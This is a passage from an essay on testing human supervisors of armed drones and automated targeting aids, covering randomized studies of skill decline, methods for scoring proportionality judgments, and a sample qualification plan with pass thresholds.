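1. All 12 crews take an unaided test before any of them has the tool.
2. Every three months, the tool goes to three more crews chosen at random.
3. All the crews repeat the unaided test every three months, always on new cases.
4. Researchers compare crews that have had the tool for different lengths of time on the same date, so that a change in the war or the season affects both sides of the comparison.
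5. Half of the crews, again chosen at random, get extra unaided practice, to find out whether it prevents any decline.

Randomizing the order avoids much of the uncertainty in the before-and-after studies of colonoscopy. If skill stayed the same although practice fell, automation would be less of a threat to supervisors' skill than Bainbridge thought. If skill fell only in crews without the extra practice, the armed force would know to fund that practice. Twelve crews might be too few to detect a small decline, and the experiment would measure only the kinds of error that researchers had thought to plant.

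### Scoring decisions on which experts disagree

These calculations depend on knowing the right answer. Evaluators can establish whether a vehicle was an ambulance, but they cannot always establish whether destroying a launcher was worth the risk to the people beside it, because the legal rule on proportionality sets no numerical threshold.

*Unreliable Protection* (2020), by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested how reliably people apply this rule. The participants included 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The researchers examined whether experts agreed with each other, whether people's answers changed with the facts that should matter, and whether biases swayed them. The study found that experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, while laypeople did not.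 But the experts disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths were acceptable. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

The simplest approach is to score outcomes, for instance by counting the civilians who die in a simulated attack. This keeps attention on the people the law protects, but it rewards luck. Two supervisors might approve the same attack on the same evidence, and a bus might drive into the target area in only one of the simulations. Scoring outcomes could also teach supervisors to refuse every attack, unless the simulation includes the harm done by enemies who escape. Outcomes are more useful when evaluators can simulate the same decision hundreds of times, as they could by repeatedly running a drone under the same written limits.

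Evaluators can score reasons instead. They might give credit if the supervisor noticed the civilians, considered waiting until they had left, and explained what the attack would achieve. Two supervisors can then disagree and both score well, but this approach favours people who write or speak well, and some will learn to recite the expected points. Supervisors may also come up with their reasons after deciding. Evaluators can partly check for this in the console record, because a supervisor who claims to have weighed the danger to a nearby school should have looked at the school before approving the attack. Two raters should also score each answer separately. If they often disagree, the score depends too much on who marks it.

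Agreement with a panel of experts is easier to calculate. In the Patriot course, Graves and colleagues had trainees rank possible actions, squared the differences between their rankings and the experts', and added them up. In one example, a trainee close to the experts scored 2, another scored 24, and the worst possible score was 26. This works well for deciding which of several incoming aircraft to deal with first, if experts largely agree, but it can reward conformity when moral decisions are disputed.

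Suppose ten experts say that a certain attack could justify at most 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 40 civilian deaths. The average is 8.3, but a trainee who answers "eight" agrees with only one expert. Marking "zero" or "15" as wrong would hide that experts gave those answers too. A score from software, such as West Point's, has a similar weakness if people set its thresholds without agreeing on them.

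Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by adapting Statman and colleagues' criteria to pairs of cases. One pair might differ only in whether two or 12 civilians are near the target. A supervisor who accepts the attack with 12 and refuses it with two is inconsistent, whatever the right answer is. In another pair, only the wording of the machine's recommendation changes, so the decision should stay the same. The cases in each pair should come weeks apart, so that the supervisor doesn't recognise the second one.

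A supervisor could be consistently callous, so the test also needs clear cases on which nearly all experts agree, such as soldiers who are visibly surrendering. Supervisors should have to get these right, while disputed cases count only towards the scores for consistency and reasons. *In Bello Proportionality* suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. Evaluators can observe part of that character by having a commander press the supervisor over the radio to approve an unlawful attack and seeing whether the supervisor refuses.

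### A plan for one drone supervisor

An air force wants to qualify a captain to supervise four armed drones. Each drone proposes a target and strikes it after 30 seconds unless the captain vetoes the attack. The captain has a warning tool that scores how suspicious each target looks. In the illustrative plan below, evaluators from outside the unit would write the test cases.

| When | What the captain does | What the evaluators measure |
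|---|---|---|
| Before qualifying, week 1 | Judges 500 new cases without the tool, 100 of them faulty, in five sessions of about 50 minutes | To pass, the captain may miss at most 13 faults and make at most 12 wrongful stops |
| Week 2 | Judges another 500 new cases with the tool on | Whether the captain and the tool do better together than either does alone |
| Week 3 | Works two 12-hour simulated watches with a crew, with a fault late in one of them and a handover in both | Who noticed the fault, whom they told, and whether the crew stopped the attack in time |
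| Week 4 | Judges 20 clear ethical cases, 20 matched pairs and six disputed cases, and faces one unlawful order under pressure | Correct decisions in the clear cases, consistency in the pairs, reasons in the disputed cases, and refusal of the order |
| Every six months, just before refresher training | Repeats the week 1 test with new cases | Whether the captain still meets the standard |

If a captain misses no more than 13 of 100 faults, the result supports a detection rate of at least 80 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the captain wrongly stops no more than 12 of 400 correct actions, the result supports a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. A captain who really catches 90 per cent of faults would meet the detection standard nearly nine times in ten. Supporting a detection rate of 90 per cent would require a limit of four misses, and a captain who really catches 95 per cent of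 faults would fail that stricter standard more than half the time. Someone senior has to choose between these standards and take responsibility for the faults that the chosen one allows.

Two watches with only one fault in total give almost no evidence of how often this captain would catch a fault at four in the morning. The evaluators should combine those results across the unit and use them to judge its shift lengths and procedures. The 20 clear ethical cases are also too few to prove that the captain is reliable. If the captain gets one wrong, he or she should discuss it, receive more training, and then answer new cases before going on duty.

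The captain's commander learns only whether the captain is qualified. Trainers see the details, but promotion boards see none of the scores. Ordinary practice is not part of the evaluation, so the captain can make mistakes and ask about them.

Suppose the captain misses nine faults in the first test and qualifies, then misses 24 six months later. The captain comes off duty, and an instructor mixes the 24 missed cases with correct ones and presents them again without a time limit. If the captain now finds 20 of the 24, the captain probably still has the knowledge but needs practice at finding the decisive clue quickly. If most of the unit's supervisors have the same result, the 30-second veto period may be too short, and the air force should lengthen it before sending anyone back to class.
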